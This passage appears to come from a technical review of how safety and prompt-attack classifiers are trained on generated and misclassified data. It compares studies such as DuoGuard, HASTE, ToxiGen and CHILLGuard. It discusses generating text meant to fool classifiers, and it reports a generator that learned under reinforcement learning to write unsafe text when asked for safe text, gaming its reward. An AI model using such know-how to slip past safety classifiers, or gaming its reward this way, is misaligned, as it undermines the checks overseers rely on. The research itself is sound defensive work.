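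DuoGuard also did well against other safety classifiers. Its English average of 74.9 compares with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, the best of the others that Deng and colleagues tested. The lead was uneven, as these English F1 scores show:

| Benchmark | DuoGuard | Best of the other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 54.6 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 72.3 |
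| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 62.3 |

DuoGuard's seed data include the training sets of BeaverTails and ToxicChat, which probably helped it on their test sets. Because the other classifiers had different training data and designs, these results are weak evidence about the selection rule.

Deng and colleagues then used the data they had collected with the 0.5-billion-parameter classifier to train two larger models. Across the four languages, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74.7 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 73.3, about the same as DuoGuard. The Llama model beat the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model, by more than 28 points.

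This was not strictly misclassified-only training for the larger models, because they might have labelled many of the small model's failures correctly. The good results suggest that those failures are useful for training other models too. If so, a developer could run a small model on a large pool of examples and train a larger model on the ones the small model misclassifies. But we can't tell how much the failures contributed from the comparison with Llama Guard 3. We would need the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on the seeds.

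### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem that DuoGuard's loop converges might seem to justify training on failures. It treats the generator G and the classifier C as players in a game with the objective

min over C, max over G: E[−ln p_C(y|x)] − β KL(G ‖ G₀).

Here x is a text the generator writes, y is its assigned label and p_C(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives that label. The first term is the classifier's average loss, which the generator is trained to raise and the classifier is trained to lower. The second term penalizes the generator for moving away from its original version G₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Deng and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing alone. If β is large enough, repeated updates approach this equilibrium at a steady rate.

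The first term averages over everything the generator writes, so the theorem describes training on all the output of a steered generator. The working algorithm adds only the failures to a large set of seeds. This difference matters most for ambiguous texts. Suppose the generator writes ten near-identical texts per round, seven labeled "unsafe" and three labeled "safe". In the theorem, the classifier's best response is a score of 0.7.

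When the training set gains only misclassified examples, a classifier that classifies these texts as unsafe receives only the three copies labeled "safe". Once the "safe" copies in the training set outnumber the "unsafe" ones, it classifies the texts as safe and receives the seven "unsafe" copies instead. If the generator stays the same and the seeds contain nothing similar, the two counts stay close as the total grows. The score therefore drifts toward 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the predicted label can keep changing between rounds.

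The proof also requires a much weaker push toward hard examples than DuoGuard used. In the theorem, the generator's best response is to multiply each text's original probability by p_C(y|x)^(−1/β), then rescale. If the classifier gives a text's assigned label a probability of 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.26 with β = 10 and 10 with β = 1. The proof needs a certain product of constants to be below 1, but its assumptions make that product at least 8/β, so β must be greater than 8. Deng and colleagues set it to 0.01 in the experiments. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the loop converges, though it still may, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

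Even where the theorem applies, convergence does not show whether the final classifier is better than one trained without steering or filtering. The evidence for DuoGuard's selection rule therefore comes from the experiments.

### Failures as seeds for the next round

A developer can also use failures as examples for generating new text. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) did this at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*. Their classifier detects prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions or safety rules. They started with an existing open detector and about 4,500 attack prompts, using 3,500 as seeds and setting aside 1,000 for evaluation.

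In each round, a language model wrote new attack prompts based on samples of five earlier ones. The five were all original seeds in one configuration, all attacks that the detector had missed in another, and three seeds and two missed attacks in a third. Using missed attacks this way is called hard-negative mining, or mining for short. Chen and colleagues ran each configuration with and without paraphrasing the new prompts, and retrained the detector after five and ten rounds. Before any retraining, the detector's accuracy on the evaluation set was 82.12%.

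| Source of the five prompts | Paraphrasing | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seeds | no | 81.06% | 92.80% |
| Failures | no | 93.62% | 93.96% |
| 3:2 mix | no | 92.82% | 93.74% |
| Original seeds | yes | 93.94% | 94.14% |
| Failures | yes | 93.23% | 94.24% |
| 3:2 mix | yes | 93.94% | 93.84% |

After five rounds, the detector trained with mining had made nearly all its gains, while the one trained without mining or paraphrasing had not improved. Chen and colleagues conclude that mining halves the number of rounds needed. But the detector trained without mining had almost caught up by ten rounds, so more text could largely replace mining. More varied text could too, since paraphrasing alone worked as well as mining after only five rounds.

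The differences in the last column are too small to rank the methods. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06/1,000), or about 0.75 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it would need to exceed about 2 points to be distinguishable from chance. The largest difference in the column is 1.44 points. Because every detector was tested on the same prompts, a paired comparison could detect smaller differences, but it would require the results for each prompt.

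The gap of 12.56 points after five rounds is more than eight standard errors, so the choice of evaluation prompts cannot explain it. It could still be partly due to luck in training, because fine-tuning the same model on the same data can give different results, and the table gives no range from repeated runs. The claim that mining saves rounds depends heavily on one detector, which scored 81.06% after five rounds and gained nearly 12 points in the next five. Another configuration without mining, which combined paraphrasing with other surface changes, had reached 92.22% by round five. Retraining the 81.06% detector several times would show whether its score was typical.

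### What the detector was retrained on

The researchers behind HASTE describe their retraining data in conflicting ways, so it is unclear whether they retrained the classifier only on its failures. In one passage, they retrain at rounds five and ten on selected misclassified examples, both missed attacks and false alarms. In another, they combine all the attack prompts that pass an evaluation step with an equal number of benign prompts, and train on 80% of the result. In their description of the experimental set-up, they add misclassified samples to a training pool after each round.

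If training used all the generated prompts, the results compare different ways of choosing seeds. If it used only the failures, the configurations also differed greatly in the number of new training examples. After one round, the original detector misclassified about 4% of the test examples in the pool generated from original seeds and about 41% in the pool generated from failures. The configuration without mining would then have had roughly a tenth as many new training examples, which could explain its slow start even if each example was just as useful. In either case, the experiment doesn't compare training on all of a pool with training on only the failures from that same pool.

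The pools also differed much more in difficulty than the retrained detectors did in accuracy. By round ten, the original detector correctly classified 66.16% of examples with paraphrasing alone, but only 31.76% with paraphrasing and mining. The detectors trained in those two configurations scored 94.14% and 94.24%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the evaluation set may be too easy to reveal the added robustness from harder examples, and they propose harder sets as future work. Their explanation is plausible because the evaluation attacks came from the same collection as the seeds, and a detector could improve on unusual attacks without improving on these. The experiment shows that mining finds more of a detector's weaknesses, but not that training on them makes a better detector than training on paraphrases alone.

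### Most of the gain was on benign prompts

Another reason for caution is that most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Before retraining, the detector caught between 92.8% and 97.6% of attacks, depending on the type, but correctly passed only 70.4% of benign prompts. After five rounds, it passed 89.7% with failures as seeds and 90.3% with the mix, but only 63.5% with original seeds. No configuration gained more than 6.2 points on any type of attack. The overall accuracy of 82.12% implies that about half of the evaluation prompts were benign, so the larger gains on those prompts outweighed any gains on attacks.

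This is odd because the generator wrote only attacks, and the benign prompts came from a separate collection of about 40,000. If the retraining set included the detector's false alarms from that collection, the detector learned directly from its mistakes on benign prompts, and the generated attacks may have contributed little to the gain. The result would then support training on failures in general, but it would be weak evidence about training on synthetic ones.

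The breakdown also appears to contain an error. For every type of prompt, two mining configurations have exactly the same results as their counterparts with added surface changes, but the overall accuracies differ by 0.69 and 0.92 points. At least some of these figures must be wrong, so the pattern across configurations is more reliable than any single number.

Chen and colleagues also tested the detector on evaluation prompts whose surface form they had altered. Retraining on the mix of seeds and failures raised the share of benign prompts it passed from 27.6% to 90.3%, but lowered the share of role-play attacks it caught from 98.4% to 88.2%, so it missed about seven times as many attacks. Retraining may have moved the detector's scores toward "benign" as well as improving its judgement.

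Lower false-alarm rates may also fail to carry over to prompts from other sources. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports retraining two fine-tuned prompt-injection detectors with up to 419 extra benign prompts that contained security-related language. People curated these prompts without using the detectors' errors. Over five training runs for each detector, the reduction in false alarms did not extend to 872 difficult benign prompts from external sources, with either 100 or all 419 of the curated prompts. The paper leaves open whether extra prompts chosen to resemble the external ones would have helped. HASTE's results need the same kind of external test before a developer can rely on them.

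### Text written against a classifier

Researchers were generating text to be difficult for a particular safety classifier before today's chatbots existed. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. Existing classifiers often flagged harmless statements for mentioning a minority and missed hateful ones that contained no slurs. Most of the statements came from ordinary generation, but for 14,174 of them the researchers used a classifier to influence GPT-3's choice of words, so that the classifier would mislabel toxic statements as benign and benign ones as toxic.

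They then compared the two kinds of text in training sets of equal size, using only a sample of the ordinary statements. DuoGuard's comparison lacks this control, though the two sets here came from different generation methods rather than one pool. They fine-tuned two classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, on each set and on both together. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

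| Classifier and test set | Before fine-tuning | Adversarial text | Ordinary text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| HateBERT, Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| HateBERT, DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| HateBERT, ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa, Social Bias Frames | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
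| RoBERTa, DynaHate | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

On the first three test sets for each classifier, which contain human-written text, fine-tuning on either adversarial or ordinary text raised the average of the six results from 0.56 to 0.61. Adversarial text had a clear advantage only on ToxiGen's own test set. That set includes statements generated by both methods, so classifiers trained on adversarial text benefited partly from having seen that style before. Although the researchers generated the adversarial text against a version of HateBERT, on human-written text it did slightly worse than ordinary text for HateBERT and slightly better for RoBERTa.

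Wrong labels may have hidden some of the adversarial set's value. Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each statement according to what they had asked GPT-3 to write, then had annotators judge a sample of statements from 125 prompts. Only 40.3% of the statements meant to be toxic matched their label with the adversarial method, compared with 67.7% for ordinary generation, because the classifier had pushed GPT-3 toward text that looked benign and often was. For statements meant to be benign, the shares were 92.1% and 95.2%. Overall, about 34% of the adversarial sample was mislabelled, compared with 18% of the ordinary one. The adversarial set still performed as well as the ordinary set, which suggests that its correctly labelled examples may have been more useful. Some later developers try to remove such errors before selecting hard examples. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data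 and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, drops the 20% of examples with the highest loss and then keeps those with above-average loss.

Adversarial generation is also a much looser filter than keeping only misclassified examples. In the annotated sample, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the adversarial statements and 16.8% of the ordinary ones, so a developer who kept only misclassified statements would have discarded nearly three-quarters of the adversarial set.

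Training on both sets gave the best result in seven of the eight rows and tied for best in the other. On human-written text, it raised the average AUC to 0.66. The combined set was presumably twice as large as either one, so the improvement could come from the extra text, the greater variety or both. A third training set with twice as many ordinary statements would have distinguished these explanations, and Hartvigsen and colleagues had more than enough ordinary text to build one.

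## How far does adding all the generated data get?

Adding every generated text to the seed data usually improves a safety classifier, sometimes by more than 10 points of F1. The gains tend to shrink as the pool grows. On one benchmark of real chatbot prompts, they partly reversed between 100,000 texts and a million, and discarding the texts that looked least like real prompts then helped far more than adding more texts had. None of the experiments below trained a classifier only on the generated texts it misclassified, so they don't show whether that would work better than using all of them.

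### The best case for volume

The cleanest test of how much data volume helps comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to stop jailbreaks, prompting tricks that get a chatbot to give out dangerous information. They wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics, and had a language model generate queries and answers for each topic. They then varied these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreak templates. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of this dataset, with about 70,000 prompts, to train detectors that need less compute.

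Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on subsets of the training data and tested each version on jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Larger subsets gave substantially higher recall. Because the subsets came from the same data, the classifiers differed only in how much they had trained on. They compared recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so a classifier could not gain recall just by scoring everything higher. The training data also contained ordinary harmless text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding synthetic data.

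A second experiment held the amount of text at a quarter of the full scale and increased the number of transformations. Recall generally rose again, so a larger pool may help partly because it is more varied. The pool's topics also matter, since adding synthetic texts on permitted topics, such as school chemistry or cleaning products, improved robustness by over 40% compared with using only a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text.

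Sharma and colleagues removed refusals from their generated data. They also left out a whole batch of automatically generated attacks because the supposedly benign examples in it were too close to the forbidden topics and made the training data noisier, although similar data had improved an earlier version of their system. They warn that low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse, but say that controlled experiments do not support all of their practical advice. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) also filter their data, keeping every text that passes a debate among language models about whether its label is right. They found both the debate and the variety of the texts critical.

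Sharma and colleagues also used their classifier's mistakes, but to choose topics for new data rather than to select individual examples. When a version of the classifier refused too many harmless queries on a topic, they added that topic to the list of permitted ones, generated new text for it and retrained. This reduced false alarms in preliminary experiments. They did not need to discard the texts that the classifier already got right.

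A classifier's design also affects how much data it can use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the chatbot it protects. They used about 25% of their dataset because more examples did not improve the probe. A probe learns one weight for each activation and cannot change the activations, which probably limits what it can learn from further examples. To reduce false alarms, they suggest targeted synthetic data that teaches the intended boundary.

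Gains from volume also flattened for a small fine-tuned classifier. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 harmful instructions, paired each with a refusal, a harmful answer and no answer, and labelled all the pairs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. They then trained a 435-million-parameter classifier to imitate Llama Guard 3 on these pairs and on an existing dataset, WildGuardMix. The generated data raised AUPR from 0.796 to 0.836 and F1 from 0.727 to 0.736, averaged over four benchmarks and three training runs. AUPR kept rising as the number of generated instructions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, but by smaller and smaller amounts, which Lee and colleagues say may be due to redundancy.

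The gain was also uneven. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, AUPR rose from 0.787 to 0.879, while on WildGuardMix's own test set it fell slightly, from 0.834 to 0.827. The classifier already had real training data for WildGuardMix, so generated text could add less there. More data can also make up for a lack of targeting. The detector that Chen and colleagues retrained without mining its failures nearly caught up with the targeted version after ten rounds.

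### From 100,000 texts to a million

Researchers at Apple varied the amount of generated text over a wider range in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. Their classifier was a 300-million-parameter language model. Using examples from public datasets and from people hired to probe for weaknesses, they generated 800,000 new queries and 200,000 paraphrases of existing ones. Half of the texts were safe, and an uncensored language model wrote the unsafe half.

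The table gives F1 and AUPR on three benchmarks, and F1 on a fourth, HarmBench.

| Synthetic texts | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR | OpenAI F1 | OpenAI AUPR | WildGuard F1 | WildGuard AUPR | HarmBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4918 | 0.4416 | 0.6324 | 0.7023 | 0.8290 | 0.8990 | 0.8457 |
| 100,000 | 0.5887 | 0.6659 | 0.6270 | 0.6970 | 0.7760 | 0.8620 | 0.8587 |
| 200,000 | 0.5811 | 0.6436 | 0.6500 | 0.7372 | 0.8125 | 0.8944 | 0.8588 |
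| 500,000 | 0.5598 | 0.6560 | 0.6611 | 0.7425 | 0.7964 | 0.8746 | 0.8674 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5538 | 0.5648 | 0.6470 | 0.7460 | 0.8551 | 0.8903 | 0.8810 |

On ToxicChat's real prompts, all of the benefit came from the first 100,000 synthetic texts, which raised F1 by almost 0.10 and AUPR by 0.22. Every further increase lowered F1, and the last one, to one million texts, also lowered AUPR by 0.09. Adding all one million still gave better results than adding none.

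HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, so a classifier cannot raise a false alarm on it. Precision is always 1, and F1 equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall. F1 rises at every step up to the full million examples, from 0.8457 to 0.881, which means that recall rises from 73.3% to 78.7%. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 1, so these scores cannot be used to tell a better classifier from one that simply flags more.

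The best amount of data also depends on the metric. Averaged over the three benchmarks that include safe prompts, F1 is highest with a million synthetic texts (0.685, against 0.651 with none). Average AUPR peaks at 0.758 with 200,000 or 500,000 texts and falls to 0.734 with a million. On WildGuard, F1 is also highest with a million texts, but AUPR is below the original data's 0.899 at every amount of synthetic text tested.

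Part of the decline on ToxicChat may come from the balance of safe and unsafe text. Half of the synthetic texts are labeled "unsafe", whereas only 7.1% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic. If the unsafe share of a classifier's training data rose from 7.1% to 50% and nothing else changed, its logits would rise by about ln(0.929/0.071), or 2.6. It would then flag more safe prompts as unsafe, and F1 would probably fall. But adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change how the texts are ranked, so it cannot explain the drop in AUPR. A more likely cause is that the generated texts outweighed the real prompts, since a million texts outnumber the whole ToxicChat collection by almost 100 to 1. Wrong labels may also have contributed.

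The differences between neighbouring rows are mostly small, and the table has no repeated runs. The same model's F1 on ToxicChat was only 0.2305 in an earlier test in the paper with a longer training run, so this score depends heavily on the training set-up. The large initial gain and the final drop in AUPR are more reliable than the exact order of the rows.

Another result from the study shows that F1 can be misleading here. The researchers cleaned the original data by dropping examples with unusually high loss, which are often mislabeled, and added no synthetic text. F1 on ToxicChat rose to 0.5885, almost exactly the same as with 100,000 synthetic texts, but AUPR was only 0.434, compared with 0.666 with the synthetic texts. Cleaning improved the classifier's decisions at the threshold but not its ranking, while the synthetic texts improved both. Cleaning also raised F1 on HarmBench to 0.9882,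 far above the result with a million synthetic texts.

The Apple researchers say that adding data was enough to surpass the best published results on HarmBench and WildGuard. They took those results from Lee and colleagues, who tested prompts together with responses, whereas the Apple classifier saw only prompts, so the scores are not comparable.

### Keeping the texts that resemble real prompts

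The study's largest improvement on ToxicChat came from discarding synthetic texts. The researchers used an existing safety classifier, the one from HarmAug, to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They compared the embeddings of synthetic texts with those of a small set of real validation prompts and kept the texts that were similar enough. In symbols, with S the synthetic texts, R the real ones and f(x) the embedding of x, they kept

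{s ∈ S : max over r ∈ R of cos(f(s), f(r)) ≥ 0.60}.

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Compared with training on the million unfiltered examples, the filter raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77 and AUPR from 0.56 to 0.79.

A smaller training set probably explains only part of the filter's gain. Without any filter, cutting the training set from a million texts to 100,000 raised F1 by 0.03 and AUPR by 0.10, compared with 0.22 and 0.23 for the filter. The comparison is rough because the researchers do not report how many texts passed the filter. Training on a random subset of the same size would have separated the effect of filtering from the effect of size.

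The description of the method is also inconsistent. The formula compares each synthetic text with its nearest real prompt, but the accompanying steps compare it with the average of the real prompts that have the same label. Under the formula, one real example of a rare kind of harm, such as a coded request for drugs, is enough to keep similar synthetic texts. Comparing with the average favours texts that are typical of their class and could discard the rare ones. It could also discard some mislabelled texts, since a harmless request labelled "unsafe" may not resemble the average unsafe prompt.

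The real prompts gave the classifier trained on filtered data an advantage over the unfiltered one. Both they and the test prompts came from ToxicChat, so the filter selected texts that resembled the test. This is reasonable for a developer who has a sample of the traffic her classifier will see, but she could also add those real prompts to her training set, and the study does not compare the two uses. It also gives no results for the filtered data on the other benchmarks, where selecting for resemblance to ToxicChat might have lowered performance.

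The filter doesn't check whether the classifier already gets a text right, so it can keep many easy texts and discard failures that resemble nothing in real traffic. Using only misclassified examples removes the easy texts but keeps the unrealistic failures. A developer could combine the two methods by removing unrealistic texts first and then looking for failures among the rest, but the Apple researchers did not test this.

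### Tuning the generator on hard examples

The same study also tried to make the generated text more difficult. The starting point was a classifier trained on cleaned data from ToxicChat, WildGuard and a third dataset, SALAD-Bench. The procedure had four steps:

1. Compute the classifier's loss on every training example.
2. Drop the 20% of examples with the highest loss, as likely errors or outliers, and keep those of the rest whose loss is above average.
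3. Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter generator on the examples kept.
4. Have the generator write 10,000 new texts, and train the classifier further on all of them.

Step 2 selects almost the opposite of what misclassified-only would. Misclassified examples have the highest losses, so dropping the 20% with the highest loss removes all of the classifier's mistakes if it gets fewer than 20% of its training examples wrong, which is likely after training on them. The generator would then learn only from examples that the classifier got right with some difficulty. This selection applies only to the examples used to tune the generator, and the classifier trains on the whole new pool, so the method is keep-all with a tuned generator.

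| Benchmark | F1 before | F1 after | AUPR before | AUPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.6856 | 0.5721 | 0.7371 | 0.7829 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| WildGuard | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.914 |
| HarmBench | 0.839 | 0.874 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On ToxicChat, F1 fell by 0.11 while AUPR rose by 0.05. The classifier got better at ranking toxic prompts above harmless ones but worse at deciding which to flag. This can happen if the new texts push most of its scores upward. To illustrate, we can invent counts that match the reported F1 scores for 1,000 prompts, of which 71 are toxic, as in ToxicChat. If the old classifier catches 49 of the toxic prompts and raises 23 false alarms, its F1 is 0.685. If the new one catches 55 but raises 66 false alarms, its F1 is 0.573. The rise in recall on HarmBench, from 72% to 78%, is consistent with this example.

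If the scores have only shifted, the developer can fix the problem without retraining by raising the decision threshold until the false-positive rate on real prompts is acceptable again. The new classifier may then catch more toxic prompts than the old one did. A higher AUPR does not guarantee this, because AUPR averages over all thresholds and the developer will use only one. If she has no real prompts to set a new threshold with, the old classifier is the safer choice for traffic like ToxicChat's.

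The improvement in AUPR is also not clear evidence that hard examples help. The researchers did not train a classifier on 10,000 texts from the untuned generator, or on 10,000 from the same generator tuned on random examples. Either control could have produced a similar gain.

They then trained the generator further with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write the kinds of text that earn a high reward. The reward was the classifier's loss. This left the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat at 0.5662 and its AUPR at 0.7756, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A second round lowered them to 0.4704 and 0.6942. AUPR was now below its starting value of 0.7371, so changing the threshold alone would not have repaired the classifier.

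This happened because the generator had learned to write unsafe text when prompted for safe text, and safe text when prompted for unsafe, as the researchers found by reading its output. DuoGuard's harm ratings are meant to block this shortcut, but the Apple reward had no such check. Under reinforcement learning methods with weaker constraints, the generator failed more obviously, producing strings of repeated words and symbols.

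### Keeping every text from a steered generator

In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted DuoGuard's loop for a Chinese-language classifier, but dropped the rule that only examples the classifier got wrong join the training set. They had a generator rewrite each of 405,007 seed examples four times and added all of the rewrites, about 1.6 million, to the training set, where they made up 80% of the examples. They then retrained the classifier from scratch.

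They used misclassification only in the next step, to tune the generator. They ran the retrained classifier over the rewrites and, as in DuoGuard, built preference pairs that favoured the rewrites it misclassified. The generator also rated the quality of each text, and they prioritised the misclassified rewrites with the highest ratings. The tuned generator's new rewrites then replaced the first set. Both rounds used four rewrites per seed, so the two training sets were about the same size and the second round tests a change of generator rather than an increase in data.

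Yu and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes. The table shows F1 on their own test set:

| Training data | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 63.80 | 79.89 | 78.87 |
| Seeds and all first-round rewrites | 77.43 | 85.46 | 84.42 |
| Seeds and rewrites after standard preference training | 72.57 | 88.45 | 88.85 |
| Seeds and rewrites after adjusted preference training | 82.72 | 89.43 | 89.77 |

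Adding all the rewrites from the original generator raised F1 by 13.6 points for the smallest classifier and by about 5.5 for the other two. In DuoGuard's experiment, adding all the generated data gained only 0.8 points.

Standard preference training (DPO) then raised F1 by 3.0 points at 4 billion parameters and by 4.4 at 8 billion, but lowered it by 4.9 at 1.7 billion. Much of the drop came from one group of harms, inaccurate or unreliable content, where the smallest classifier's F1 fell from 68.05 to 53.92. A pool of harder texts can thus be worse than an ordinary pool of the same size, at least for a small model.

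Yu and colleagues blame the penalty that keeps the generator close to its original version, because DPO applies it equally to easy and hard pairs. Their adjusted method multiplies the penalty's strength β by

σ(R_batch) / σ(R_average),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and R measures how strongly the generator already favours the preferred text in each pair, on average over the current batch or over training so far. When the generator already separates a batch of pairs well, the penalty grows and the generator changes less. When it separates them poorly, the penalty shrinks. With this change, the smallest classifier reached 82.72, or 5.3 points above the result with ordinary rewrites.

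The adjustment is mild. The ratio stays between 0.5 and 2 as long as both values of R are positive, and it is only 1.17 when R_batch = 1 and R_average = 0.5. Yet F1 at the smallest model size differed by 10 points between the two methods. The differences at the larger sizes were about 1 point, and the table gives no range from repeated runs, so the recovery at 1.7 billion parameters may be partly due to chance in training.

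Wrong labels could also have contributed. The researchers looked for the classifier's mistakes among rewrites it had already trained on. A text that a classifier still gets wrong after training on it is more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled than a misclassified text it has never seen. The generator's ratings measured writing quality and did not check the label, so preference training may have encouraged some of the same errors the Apple researchers found.

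The test set probably makes all of these methods look better than they are. Of its 51,745 prompts, language models wrote 31,961 by rewriting real prompts and 18,600 by adapting text from the web. Only 1,184, or 2.3%, are original user prompts. Training on 1.6 million rewrites exposes a classifier to the style of most of the test set, which may be why adding data helped so much more here than on ToxicChat. In another of the paper's experiments, leaving out the prompt-engineered rewriting lowered F1 by 4.5 to 6.9 points, which is consistent with this explanation because that kind of rewriting produced 62% of the test prompts.

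The finished classifiers also did well on other Chinese-language benchmarks, where the 8-billion-parameter version averaged about 76.3 and Llama Guard 3 about 67.6. But Yu and colleagues compared training methods only on the test set they built, so the comparison does not show how much of that lead came from the rewrites. They also had what they needed to directly compare training on all the rewrites with training on only the misclassified ones. They could have run the seed-only classifier over the first 1.6 million rewrites, then trained another classifier on the seeds and the rewrites that the seed-only classifier got wrong.

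## What do cleaner comparisons on other tasks show?

DuoGuard's experiment did not compare training on the classifier's failures with training on an equal number of random examples from the same pool. Researchers have made that comparison in question answering, where training on random examples gave better scores on nearly every test except one made up of failures. In most studies of other tasks, training on failures improved scores on similar failures. It can help or hurt on ordinary examples, depending on the number of rounds, the labels and the data already in the training set.

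These studies mostly date from 2018 to 2021, and many used examples written by people. They typically tested BERT and RoBERTa, early language models whose large versions have about 350 million parameters, close to the size of some current safety classifiers, such as HarmAug's.

### Failures against a random sample

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and highlight the answers. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, try to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or write questions without a model. The researchers had trained both models on 23,100 existing questions. All workers had the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model. Each of the three groups wrote about 50,000 questions, five for each of the same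 10,000 passages.

The researchers then took the passages where BERT had failed at least once and built three training sets. If BERT had failed on three of a passage's five questions, the first set got those three, the second got three drawn at random from the same five, and the third got three written without a model. Each set therefore had 11,330 questions, spread over the passages in the same way.

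They trained three models on each set, with and without the 23,100 original questions. Including the originals makes the experiment resemble the situation of a safety developer deciding what to add to her seed data. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for models trained with the originals, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Questions added to the originals | Test: BERT's failures | Test: random questions from the BERT group | Test: questions written without a model | Test: original collection |
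|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT's failures | 39.9 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 72.2 |
| BERT | random, same group | 38.1 | 57.9 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| BERT | written without a model | 33.4 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 72.1 |
| RoBERTa | BERT's failures | 49.5 | 61.6 | 58.3 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa | random, same group | 47.6 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa | written without a model | 41.5 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| ELECTRA | BERT's failures | 40.9 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 72.7 |
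| ELECTRA | random, same group | 41.5 | 58.6 | 64.4 | 72.6 |
| ELECTRA | written without a model | 38.0 | 59.4 | 70.9 | 73.6 |

Compared with adding the random sample, adding only failures raised BERT's and RoBERTa's scores on new failures by less than 2 points and did not raise ELECTRA's. It lowered the three models' scores by 6 to 8 points on random questions from the same group and by 9 to 13 points on questions written without a model.

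These losses are surprisingly large given how similar the two training sets were. The 11,330 questions came from 3,412 passages, so BERT had failed on about 3.3 of the five questions per passage. It must therefore also have failed on at least two-thirds of the random sample. Replacing at most a third of the failures with questions that BERT had answered correctly was enough to change the results this much.

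Labeling errors may explain part of it. If a worker highlights the wrong words, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so these errors accumulate in a set of questions chosen because the model failed them. The researchers had other workers check only about 20% of the questions.

Gaps in the original data are another likely cause. BERT trained only on the original questions scored 73.3% on questions from the same collection but only 32.5% on the new questions written without a model. It still had a lot to learn from ordinary questions of the new kind, including some it was counted as answering correctly, because an answer needed only a 40% word-overlap score to pass. The choice of added questions made almost no difference on the original collection, which the training data already covered well. A safety developer should therefore expect the largest losses when the generated pool differs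 from the seed data, for example because it is in a new language.

Kaushik and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and found that failures were less useful per example than a random sample. They did not train a model on all five questions per passage, so their experiment doesn't show how the failures would have compared with the whole pool. The whole pool would probably have done at least as well as the random sample, since it is larger and contains the same mixture.

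They also tested whether questions written to fool a model make better training data, even when some of those questions fail to fool it. On questions that had fooled three other models in an earlier study, RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher after training on questions BERT got wrong than after training on questions written without a model. But on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, models trained on the adversarial questions usually did worse, so the better choice of training data depended on the test set.

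### Failures from a different model

DuoGuard's developers got good results when they trained larger classifiers on a small classifier's failures, but they did not compare different models for selecting the examples. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) had made that comparison for question answering. Workers wrote questions until one fooled the model they were given, which was BERT, RoBERTa or the older and weaker BiDAF. The researchers kept only the questions that fooled the model, with 10,000 for training from each model. For comparison, they took 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset.

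The table shows the percentage of exact answers RoBERTa gave after training on each set alone, averaged over ten runs. Natural Questions is a separate collection of questions written without a model.

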